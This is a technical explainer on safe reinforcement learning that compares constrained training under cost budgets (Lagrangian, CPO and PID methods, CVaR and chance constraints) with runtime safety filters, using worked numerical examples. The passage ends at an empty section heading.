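# Soft cost budgets and hard runtime guarantees: choosing between constrained training and filtering

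## Kinds of limit on a learned policy, and two ways to enforce them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to make decisions by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits to the task. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly but must not run into people, and a data network should carry as much traffic as it can without losing more than a small share of it. Engineers can build such a limit into training, or check the system's actions while it runs. Developers of large language models have the same two options and use both. They use reinforcement learning to make a model helpful without making it harmful, and they screen its outputs with separate classifiers.

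A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. It may be a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, or a language model that turns a conversation into the next words. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single trip. At each step, the system observes the current state, the policy chooses an action, and the step receives two scores, a reward and a cost. The reward measures how well the task is going, and the cost measures how far the step breaks a limit. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or the number of degrees by which a motor overheats. A budget is the largest total cost the designer allows in an episode. By convention, it applies to the average over many episodes, which is less strict than requiring every episode to stay within it.

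Many designers fold the cost into the reward as a penalty, but a fixed penalty doesn't limit the number of collisions. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a collision is penalised at 100 points, a policy will accept one whenever the expected gain elsewhere is greater than that. A budget limits the number of collisions directly, and the penalty needed to stay within that limit then has to be found.

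### Constrained training and runtime filters

Constrained training looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the average reward and the average cost, and changes the policy's parameters to raise the reward while limiting the cost. Many algorithms do this by subtracting the cost from the reward after multiplying it by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises for as long as the policy exceeds the budget. The policy learns the limit during training, and nothing checks its individual actions afterward. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main advantage of such methods is that nobody has to specify a model of the system or its surroundings, because the policy learns from experience which actions incur cost.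 The policy does have to incur some of that cost during training in order to learn this.

A runtime filter is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that would break the limit. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the controllers and filters downstream of the policy determine which command the robot carries out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the core of a typical filter as a monitor that computes a single number, the safety margin, from the current state and often the proposed action. If the margin is above a threshold, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it uses a fallback, which is an action or backup controller that the engineers trust. When the policy chooses from a list of actions, the filter can remove the unsafe ones, and when it chooses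 a quantity such as a steering angle, the filter can shift the proposal to a nearby permitted value. The share of proposed actions that the filter changes or blocks is its intervention rate. Control engineers call these components safety filters or run-time assurance, and computer scientists call them shields.

A filter can provide a hard guarantee, which is a proof that the system never breaks the limit as long as stated assumptions hold. To do this, the filter must keep the system inside a safe set, meaning the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids failure forever. A car one metre from a wall at full speed is already outside this set, because no action can prevent the crash. The filter also needs a limit that it can evaluate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit limits, for which a program can compute a formula, from implicit ones, for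 which someone must first train a function to recognise unsafe cases. A speed limit of 30 km/h is explicit, while "no dangerous advice" is implicit, so a filter for the latter is only as reliable as the trained function.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, who train humanoid and flying robots, contrast the two methods in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A filter can guarantee that the policy and filter together are safe, but it does not find the best policy under the limit. Constrained training searches for that policy, but most of its algorithms do not guarantee that the policy respects the limit throughout learning.

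### The constrained Markov decision process

Both methods need a precise statement of the limit, and the standard one comes from the Markov decision process. This model consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own budget. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives this version a unified treatment. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high.

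For one cost, the problem reads:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all policies

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the budget. E is the average over all randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. With γ = 1, every step counts equally and the constraint is E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total undiscounted cost of an episode.

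A budget on average cost allows individual trips to exceed it. For example, a robot can cross a crowded square, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or take a detour, for a reward of 6 and no cost. Its average cost per trip must not exceed 1. Always crossing would exceed this budget, while always taking the detour would earn less reward than the budget allows. The best policy chooses between the two routes with a fair coin toss before each trip, for an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 1. This policy is optimal under the constraint even though half its trips cost twice the budget.

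Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. Any method that predicts future reward can therefore also predict future cost, and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise a weighted sum of the two. This convenience is a fair reason to choose a formulation, but it is little evidence that the designer cares about the average.

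### From the average to every step

Two example policies, each run in 100-step episodes, illustrate how limits differ. Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in a single step of every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 1 at every step in 1% of episodes, for a total of 100 in each, and no cost in the rest. Both average a cost of 1 per episode.

| Limit | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | meets it (1) | meets it (1) |
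| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | CVaR(C) ≤ 1 | meets it (1) | breaks it (100) |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.5% | meets it (0%) | breaks it (1%) |
| Cap on every episode | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | meets it | breaks it |
| Cap on every step | P(cₜ ≤ 1) = 1 for all t | meets it | meets it |

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst episodes. The designer picks a share α, such as the worst 1%, and averages over that share alone. Written so that it also covers distributions with jumps, like B's, the definition is

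CVaR(C) = the minimum over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }

and the minimising z is the value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst share α from the rest. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) sets out both measures beside the constrained Markov decision process, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that CVaR can take the place of the expected cost in the constraint so as to account for rare, expensive episodes. The choice of α matters a good deal. Policy B scores 100 over its worst 1% and 20 over its worst 5%. Over all episodes it scores 1, because at α = 100% the measure is just the mean. To bring B's worst 1% down to an average of 1, its designers would have to make the expensive episodes a hundred times rarer, one in 10,000.

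A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode exceeds the budget, regardless of by how much. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes it as P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, with C discounted, where δ is the violation probability the designer tolerates. Policy B passes at δ = 1%, and would still pass if each of its bad episodes had a cost of a million. Because the constraint depends on the whole course of an episode, the paper lets the policy choose actions using information about that course as well as the current state.

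Chance constraints come in two easily confused versions. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define theirs as requiring the system to satisfy the limit at each step with probability at least p. Wachi and colleagues also describe a joint version, which covers the whole episode at once. The gap between the two grows with the length of the episode. If a robot has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe at each of 1,000 steps, it has only a 37% chance of completing the episode without a violation.

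A cap on every episode is stricter still, because no episode may exceed it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car, which must not use more energy before it reaches a charging station than its battery holds. Limiting the average is not enough here, since a car that uses one full battery per trip on average strands its driver whenever a trip takes more than that.

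A cap on every step forbids particular states or actions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a mobile robot that may crash a limited number of times per run with one that must never hit a pedestrian. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds the examples of an aircraft's attitude and a power grid's voltage, where one violation can be catastrophic. Real systems mix hard and soft limits. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on a robot's inputs, such as motor force, are typically hard, while limits on where it may go can be softer.

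The table is only roughly ordered from loose to strict. A CVaR limit of d over the worst share α of episodes is stronger than a chance constraint with the same d and α, because it implies both that at most a share α of episodes cost more than d and that the average over all episodes stays within d. A chance constraint does not imply an expected budget, as the million-point version of B shows. A cap on every step also does not always imply the matching cap on every episode, because small permitted costs add up. B never costs more than 1 in a step but still reaches 100 in total. Wachi and colleagues prove that an episode cap can be turned into a step cap whose threshold at each step is whatever remains of the budget.

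The threshold can also reverse the ranking of the two policies. If each unit of cost is a collision, A collides in every episode and B in one episode out of a hundred. An operator who must stop work after any collision will prefer B, while one who can tolerate one collision but not a hundred will prefer A.

### What a budget on the average guarantees

Brunke and colleagues sort limits into three levels, hard, probabilistic and soft. They place the expected budget at the soft level, where a method only encourages the system to respect the limit. This understates the strength of an expected budget, because if a policy actually meets one, anyone can calculate what follows, whereas a penalty guarantees nothing definite.

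The calculation needs only one assumption, that costs are never negative. If a share p of episodes each cost k or more, those episodes alone bring the average to at least p × k. An average of at most d therefore leaves room for a share of at most d/k. This is Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C]/k ≤ d/k

With a budget of 1, at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 0.1% can cost 1,000 or more. Tightening these limits requires knowing more about the policy, because A and B already reach the maximum probability for their costs: A costs at least 1 in every episode, and B costs at least 100 in 1% of episodes.

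If the cost counts violations, an episode with any violation costs at least 1. Setting k = 1 then gives

P(any violation) ≤ d

so a budget of 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes entirely clean. Wachi and colleagues reach the same result by another route. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities for each step, and that sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps. For a budget of 1 or more the bound is empty, since every probability is at most 1.

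With a suitable cost, a cumulative budget can imply a limit on the probability of a violation, but Mestres and colleagues point out that the two formulations are not equivalent. Suppose B's cost of 100 represents 100 consecutive steps inside a forbidden zone, which the robot enters in 1% of episodes. The probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of steps in the zone per episode is 1, a hundred times the budget of 0.01 that would guarantee that probability. An algorithm training to that budget would therefore reject a policy that already gives the operator what he wants.

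*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) closes the gap by redefining the cost as 1 when the system first enters a failed state and 0 at every other step. An episode's total cost is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the mean cost equals the probability of failure. B's mean cost becomes 0.01, and over a fixed number of steps a budget on the mean cost is the same limit as a cap on the probability of failure. The method assumes that failure is final, as when a walking robot falls over. It fits a forbidden zone less well if staying longer does more harm, because steps after the first add no cost.

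If the cost counts violations and every episode begins in the same state, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a violation to at most the expected budget d, which is a useful bound whenever d is below 1. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) is therefore wrong to state, as a general claim, that meeting the constraint of a constrained Markov decision process provides no safety probability for the learned policy from any initial state. The claim is a sound warning when starting states vary, because the budget averages over them. For a starting condition that occurs with probability q, the bound loosens to d/q. If 1% of trips begin on an icy road, a policy that crashes on every icy trip and on no other meets a budget of 0.01, and the bound for icy trips is 1, which rules out nothing.

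The same example shows how an average can fail after deployment because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. If a hard winter raises the share of icy trips from 1% to 10%, the policy's crash rate rises tenfold, even though the policy has not changed.

### Discounting, and a budget of exactly zero

Learning algorithms often set the discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps sums over endless episodes finite. Applied to the cost, this makes late violations cheap. A violation at step t adds only γᵗ to the total, so for the first T steps Markov's inequality yields

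P(any violation by step T) ≤ d/γᵀ

With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, the bound is 2.7% at step 100 and passes 100% at step 459. This weakness comes from the budget itself, since a policy that fails at step 459 of every episode has an expected discounted cost of 0.0099 and satisfies the constraint.

Wagener and colleagues show that when the cost marks the first failure, a discounted budget caps a weighted average of the failure probabilities over runs of every length, with weights that shrink by the factor γ for each additional step. This average can be read as the probability of failing during a run of random length. At γ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts about a hundred steps on average. That may suit a robot whose tasks take about that long. For a machine that must work all day, the remedy is to count the cost without discounting over a fixed period.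 *FISAR* (2020), a paper on training under limits on cumulative cost, notes that the cost can have its own discount factor, so the mathematics allows this.

A budget of exactly zero avoids these difficulties. A quantity that is never negative and averages zero must equal zero every time, leaving aside events of probability zero, so E[C] ≤ 0 means that no episode contains any cost. This holds with discounting, because a positive cost multiplied by γᵗ stays positive, and with a mixture of starting states. *FISAR* shows how to write a per-step limit in cumulative form by assigning a cost of 1 to each step that breaks the limit and summing these costs, undiscounted, over an episode of finite length. With a budget of zero, no step may break the limit. Brunke and colleagues observe that chance constraints likewise become hard constraints when the required probability is 1.

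In theory, a constrained Markov decision process can therefore express the strictest possible limit, but it is hard to reach that limit by training. The algorithm estimates the average cost from a finite number of episodes, so it can miss rare failures. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of completing a batch of 1,000 without a failure, and the algorithm can't distinguish it from a policy that never fails using that batch alone. A proof about a runtime filter depends on its assumptions rather than on counting failures. For some systems, no policy or filter can guarantee that the limit is met. This may be true of a drone that has to stay inside a corridor when gusts of wind have no maximum strength.

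### Limits that exist only as rates

Some limits have no meaning for a single action. Take a bank that must approve loan applicants from two groups at equal rates, to within five percentage points:

−0.05 ≤ P(approve | group 1) − P(approve | group 2) ≤ 0.05

If the bank's policy approves 60% of applicants from group 1 and 50% from group 2, it breaks the limit, but no single decision broke it. The bank could keep any one refusal and still meet the limit by reversing enough of the others.

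Constrained training can handle this limit because a rate is an average. Suppose the groups are of equal size, and each approval carries a charge of +2 in group 1 and −2 in group 2, while refusals carry none. The expected charge per application then equals the gap between the two approval rates, and two budgets of 0.05, one on the charge and one on its negative, keep the gap within 0.05 in either direction. However, costs can now be negative, so Markov's inequality no longer applies, and Wachi and colleagues state that their proofs need nonnegative costs. A budget of zero also changes meaning, since it now requires equal rates and doesn't forbid any event.

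A runtime filter that receives only one application and one proposed decision can't check a limit on the gap between groups' approval rates. An engineer could have the filter keep a running tally of approvals by group and override any decision that would push the gap past five points. But the filter would then limit the gap among decisions counted in some window of time, which can differ by chance from the gap in the policy's underlying approval rates. If a policy approves every applicant with probability one half, regardless of group, the underlying rates are identical. Yet with 100 applicants from each group in a window, the counted gap exceeds five points in about 44% of windows. The filter would keep overriding a policy that already satisfies the limit, approving or refusing people based on who had applied before them.

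Limits that no single outcome can break also occur outside lending. Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes contracts under which a network keeps loss probabilities, delays and throughput within agreed bounds for the duration of a session, provided that the user keeps to an agreed pattern of traffic. One lost packet does not violate a bound on the probability of loss. The network can still protect the loss rate through individual decisions, by turning away a new call when the links are busy, but this requires a model of how each additional call changes that rate.

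The expected budget is also a limit of this type. An episode in which policy B incurs a cost of 100 does not break a budget of 1, because the budget applies to the average across episodes. A filter that monitors one episode at a time cannot enforce that budget directly. It can enforce a stricter limit that keeps the average within budget, such as a cap of 1 on every episode. It would then intervene in B's high-cost episodes even though B was within the designer's budget.

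## How training to a cost budget works, and where it misses the budget

The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost and adjusts that price during training until the average cost meets the budget d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The method replaces the constrained problem with a single function of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

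L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Each unit of cost above the budget lowers L by λ, and each unit below it raises L by λ. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising J_R − λJ_C. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the penalised reward r − λc at each step.

### A price that follows the measured cost

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the policy to raise the penalised reward. It then compares the batch's average cost, Ĵ_C, with the budget and moves the multiplier by a step size η:

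λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĵ_C − d))

Suppose the budget is 10, the measured cost is 14, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.4. The excess is 4, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, to 0.6. A unit of cost is now worth incurring only if it brings more than 0.6 units of reward, up from 0.4 before the update. If the next batch has a measured cost of 7, the multiplier falls to 0.45. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

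Two neural networks called critics estimate future reward and cost. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute each action's advantages, which measure how much more reward (A_R) or cost (A_C) the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The policy update then uses A_R − λA_C. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the two critics separate because a single critic trained on r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed. They also divide the combined update by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise produce destabilising steps. At λ = 0.6, this gives reward 62.5% of the weight and cost 37.5%.

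PPO-Lagrangian adds these changes to PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian became a standard baseline through Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, two collections of simulated robot tasks with costs for touching hazards.

The plain update's weakness is that it responds to accumulated excess. Unless it hits zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget. If successive batches cost 14, 13, 11 and 9, the multiplier in the example goes from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.75. It is still near its peak when the cost drops below the budget, so it keeps pushing the policy toward caution. Later, it is too low when the cost climbs again. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues observed the resulting oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in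 most Safety Gym environments.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. The Lagrangian method promises this only for the policy at convergence. Their algorithm, CPO, computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update by solving a small constrained problem around the current policy πₖ:

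maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The expectations use states that the current policy visited and actions that the new policy π would choose. This lets the first constraint predict the new policy's cost from existing data, as the current cost plus an expected change. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ, and policies within δ of the current one form the trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, explains that such predictions match the true quantities in value and slope at the current policy. They become less reliable farther away, so the step needs a limit.

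For a neural network, CPO approximates reward and cost with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic, then solves for the best step. It shortens that step until the sampled estimates satisfy both the cost budget and the divergence limit. If no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update satisfies

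J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. In practice, CPO's protection comes mainly from small steps and repeated correction.

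The original experiments used simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle or gathering apples, with costs for leaving a safe region or touching bombs. CPO held the cost near its limit in every task. The Lagrangian baseline, which used equivalent trust-region updates, often over- or under-corrected. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed approximately within budget until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked before the multiplier had adjusted. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could substantially reduce reward. Fixed penalties did worse on the four-legged robot. With a coefficient of 1, it incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

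Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite the original Safety Gym benchmark, where simple Lagrangian algorithms performed as well as CPO or better. The benchmark study *GUARD* (2023) also ranks Lagrangian methods above CPO-type methods on safety. It found that CPO-type methods learned safe behaviour on simple robots but tended to sacrifice safety to preserve reward on high-dimensional ones. This would be expected if the local cost predictions become less accurate as the policy grows more complex.

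### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues instead repair the multiplier's slow response. Their rule adds a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative term, which reacts to a rise in cost since the previous batch. With Δ = Ĵ_C − d, it reads:

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, Ĵ_C − previous Ĵ_C))

The K values are gains that the designer chooses, and setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method. With both above zero, the multiplier rises and falls sooner. Suppose the cost rises from 11 to 14 in the earlier example, with K_I = 0.05, K_P = K_D = 0.1 and an accumulated excess I of 8 before the rise. The integral term contributes 0.6, the proportional term 0.4 and the derivative term 0.3, so the multiplier is 1.3, compared with 0.6 under the plain method. If the cost then drops to 9, the multiplier falls to 0.45, compared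 with 0.55 under the plain method.

In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped oscillations for robots ranging from a point to a twelve-jointed quadruped. Raising K_I alone could also remove the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. Averaged over four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training across a wide range of K_I. In one quadruped task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

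PID control corrects the timing of the penalty, but its success depends on gains that suit the task. *Saute RL* did not reproduce the benefit reported elsewhere, finding no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers even after considerable tuning.

### When no price produces the right policy

Even a perfectly responsive multiplier can fail to produce a usable policy. For example, a robot might have a budget of 2 and two actions, "fast", which earns 10 at a cost of 4, and "slow", which earns 6 at no cost. As in the crowded-square example, the best policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, which gives an average reward of 8 and an average cost of exactly 2. With a multiplier of λ, the penalised reward is 10 − 4λ for fast and 6 for slow. These are equal only at λ = 1, so fast is always the better choice below that value and slow is always the better choice above it.

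Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.45 with a step size of 0.05, and the policy fully adapts to each new value. Fast exceeds the budget by 2, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 per update until it passes from 0.95 to 1.05. The policy then switches to slow, which falls short of the budget by 2, so the multiplier returns to 0.95 and the policy switches back to fast. The two policies alternate from then on. Averaged over updates, the cost is 2 and the reward is 8, as desired. But an engineer who stops training and saves the latest policy gets either fast, which always uses double the budget, or slow, which uses none of it.

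*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in much more natural problems. In its monitoring problem, a robot moves among three locations. From R₀, it must move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and at least a third at R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every location solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each.

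Here the penalised problem gives a reward of 1 for a step at R₀, λ₁ for a step at R₁ and λ₂ for a step at R₂, apart from constants. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ on every second step, so it spends only half its time at the other two locations together, less than the required two thirds. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at R₁ forever, and similarly for R₂. If both equal 1, every location gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, so the right one can't be determined from the multipliers.

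In some constrained problems, no choice of multipliers makes the optimal policy the only one that maximises the penalised reward, so the Lagrangian method may not converge to that policy. However, if training continues indefinitely and the policy maximises the penalised reward after each multiplier update, its actions meet every constraint in the long-run average with probability 1. Their reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. This guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded, measurements are unbiased, and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. It applies to the whole run, not to a policy saved partway through.

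### Why the absence of a duality gap does not help

The result looks puzzling because constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues recall from earlier work. This means that two numbers are equal. The first is the best reward available within the budget, which is 8 in the fast/slow case. The second is found by computing the largest value of L for each λ and taking the smallest of these values. Here the largest L is 10 − 2λ for λ up to 1 and 6 + 2λ above that, so the smallest value is also 8, at λ = 1.

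Even when the optimal values agree, a policy that maximises L may not solve the constrained problem. At λ = 1, always fast, always slow and every mixture of the two give L = 8, but only the equal mixture achieves a reward of 8 within the budget. Every optimal constrained policy maximises L at the best multiplier, but other policies may too. Such ties are unavoidable whenever the constrained problem requires randomness, because maximising L is an unconstrained problem, which always has at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

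The difficulty disappears if a single policy maximises L at the best multiplier. Suppose the robot can choose any speed, and an expected cost of C brings a reward of 10√C. With multiplier λ, the best choice is C = 25/λ², so a multiplier of 3.54 gives a cost of 2. A slight increase in λ lowers the cost slightly. The Lagrangian method therefore works better on problems with continuous actions and diminishing returns than on problems with a few distinct strategies.

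Real training also adds a delay, because gradient updates change the policy gradually after a multiplier crosses a threshold. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained this way on the monitoring problem, the policy switched about 8,000 iterations after the multiplier for R₁ passed 1. The multiplier kept rising during the delay, which made the swings larger.

### Ways to obtain a usable final policy

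One remedy is to save several policies during training and choose among them at random. In the fast/slow case, two policies chosen with equal probability are enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues caution that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour, and that storing every policy from training is impractical. Their method trains one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keeps updating the multiplier during operation.

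Another remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. With temperature T, the robot then chooses fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4(1−λ)/T)). At λ = 1, the equal mixture is the only optimal policy. With T = 0.1, however, the robot still chooses fast 88% of the time at a multiplier of 0.95 and only 12% of the time at 1.05. With T = 1, it does so 55% and 45% of the time. The higher temperature makes the policy less sensitive to the multiplier, but it also adds randomness to decisions where one action is plainly better.

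The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term to the penalty:

J_R(π) − ( max(0, λ + ρ(J_C(π) − d))² − λ² ) / (2ρ)

The penalty for each additional unit of cost now depends on how far the policy is over the budget. In the fast/slow case with ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the best policy chooses fast 55% of the time and costs 2.2, whereas the plain method would always choose fast and cost 4. One multiplier update with step size ρ then raises λ to exactly 1, and the best policy becomes choosing fast and slow equally often. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this approach to make the final policy itself near-optimal, and reports that it satisfies the constraints more reliably than an earlier method that alternates policy and multiplier updates.

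The benefit of the quadratic term depends on where it is applied. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the estimated future cost of each action in each state. This gives fast and slow fixed scores, so the best policy again chooses a single action unless the scores tie. The paper's policies get their randomness from a temperature instead. Cheng and colleagues state that the added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the two-action case is a counterexample. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, the plain scores are both 8, while the augmented scores are 6 for fast and 6.5 for slow.

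The quadratic term is meant to stabilise learning when cost estimates are irregular. The method uses diffusion policies, which build an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so one policy can represent several very different good actions. It met the cost limit in every task evaluated, both in Safety-Gymnasium and on simulated robots with speed limits. The plain Lagrangian version had less stable multipliers and reached the limit more slowly. Adding the same kind of quadratic term to SAC, a standard algorithm with simpler bell-shaped action distributions, brought no consistent improvement. The evidence therefore supports combining the term with a diffusion policy, but gives little reason to expect that the term alone will stabilise other algorithms.

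For a fixed policy, solving exactly for the multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, gives zero when the cost is below the budget and the maximum allowed value when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with a continuous response that combines the mean cost with the costs of the episodes that score best after the penalty. The multiplier can then rise before the mean cost exceeds the budget, earlier than under a rule that waits for a violation.

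### Where the excess cost comes from

The first source of budget overruns is the training process, because the multiplier that sets the penalty for cost usually starts close to zero. Starting it high can prevent the policy from learning the task. Stooke and colleagues point out that proofs of convergence have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. These slow updates can allow many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. This may not matter in simulation, but on a physical robot each of those policies can cause real damage.

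Errors in measured cost also affect the multiplier. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 3.7. At a step size of 0.05, that noise alone typically moves the multiplier by 0.18 per update. Larger batches reduce the noise but make the multiplier respond more slowly.

A biased cost critic is a more persistent problem, and its effect depends on what the multiplier follows. In Stooke and colleagues' design, the multiplier follows measured episode costs, so a poor critic distorts the policy's updates but doesn't hide overspending. If the multiplier follows the critic's estimate instead, training can miss the budget permanently. With a budget of 10 and a critic that underestimates cost by 20%, the multiplier settles when the true cost is 12.5. Cheng and colleagues identify inaccurate early estimates as a cause of unstable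 multipliers, particularly when algorithms reuse data from older policies. They average several cost critics to reduce the error.

Rare costs give the algorithm little to learn from. Policy B from the previous section incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes, so its average cost equals the budget of 1. About 82% of batches of 20 episodes contain no costly episode, so the measured average is 0 and the multiplier falls. When a batch contains one costly episode, the measured average jumps to 5 and the multiplier rises sharply, although the policy has not changed. Most policy updates also use data with no example of what to avoid. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for cars at junctions without traffic lights, where cost signals can be sparse or uninformative near the edge of what is safe.

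Achiam and colleagues deal with sparse costs by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The policy then receives a signal before the failure, and the total it must keep within budget is at least as large as the original cost. This generally improved compliance in their tests. However, the extra margin depends on the learned predictor, which must be trained on some examples of failure.

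Budgets close to zero can require a very large multiplier. In the speed example, where an expected cost of C brings a reward of 10√C, the multiplier that produces an expected cost of d is 5/√d. It is 5 for a budget of 1, 50 for a budget of 0.01 and 500 for a budget of 0.0001. At λ = 50, Stooke and colleagues' rescaling gives the reward only 2% of the weight, so small errors in the cost estimate can overwhelm it. Capping the multiplier keeps the updates manageable, but a cap of 100 would leave this policy at a cost of 0.0025, 25 times the smallest budget. Small budgets don't always cause this problem. In the fast/slow example, the multiplier is 1 for every budget strictly between 0 and 4.

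When the budget is zero, the measured excess can't be negative, so the plain update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also no longer applies, because no policy can keep its cost strictly below zero. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) face the same problem in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a stricter setting where each state has its own multiplier and the policy must never violate the limit. If every policy starting from a state eventually violates the limit, that state's multiplier grows without bound, so they cap it at a large value.

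Distribution shift can push an ordinary policy over its budget because, after training, the policy has no multiplier to adjust to new costs. If heavier traffic raises the cost of fast from 4 to 6, a policy that still mixes the two actions equally costs 3, which is 50% over its budget. Retraining would reduce fast to a third of the choices. Li and colleagues add that a driving policy that doesn't explicitly estimate its own uncertainty may be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

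### How far measured costs exceed the budget

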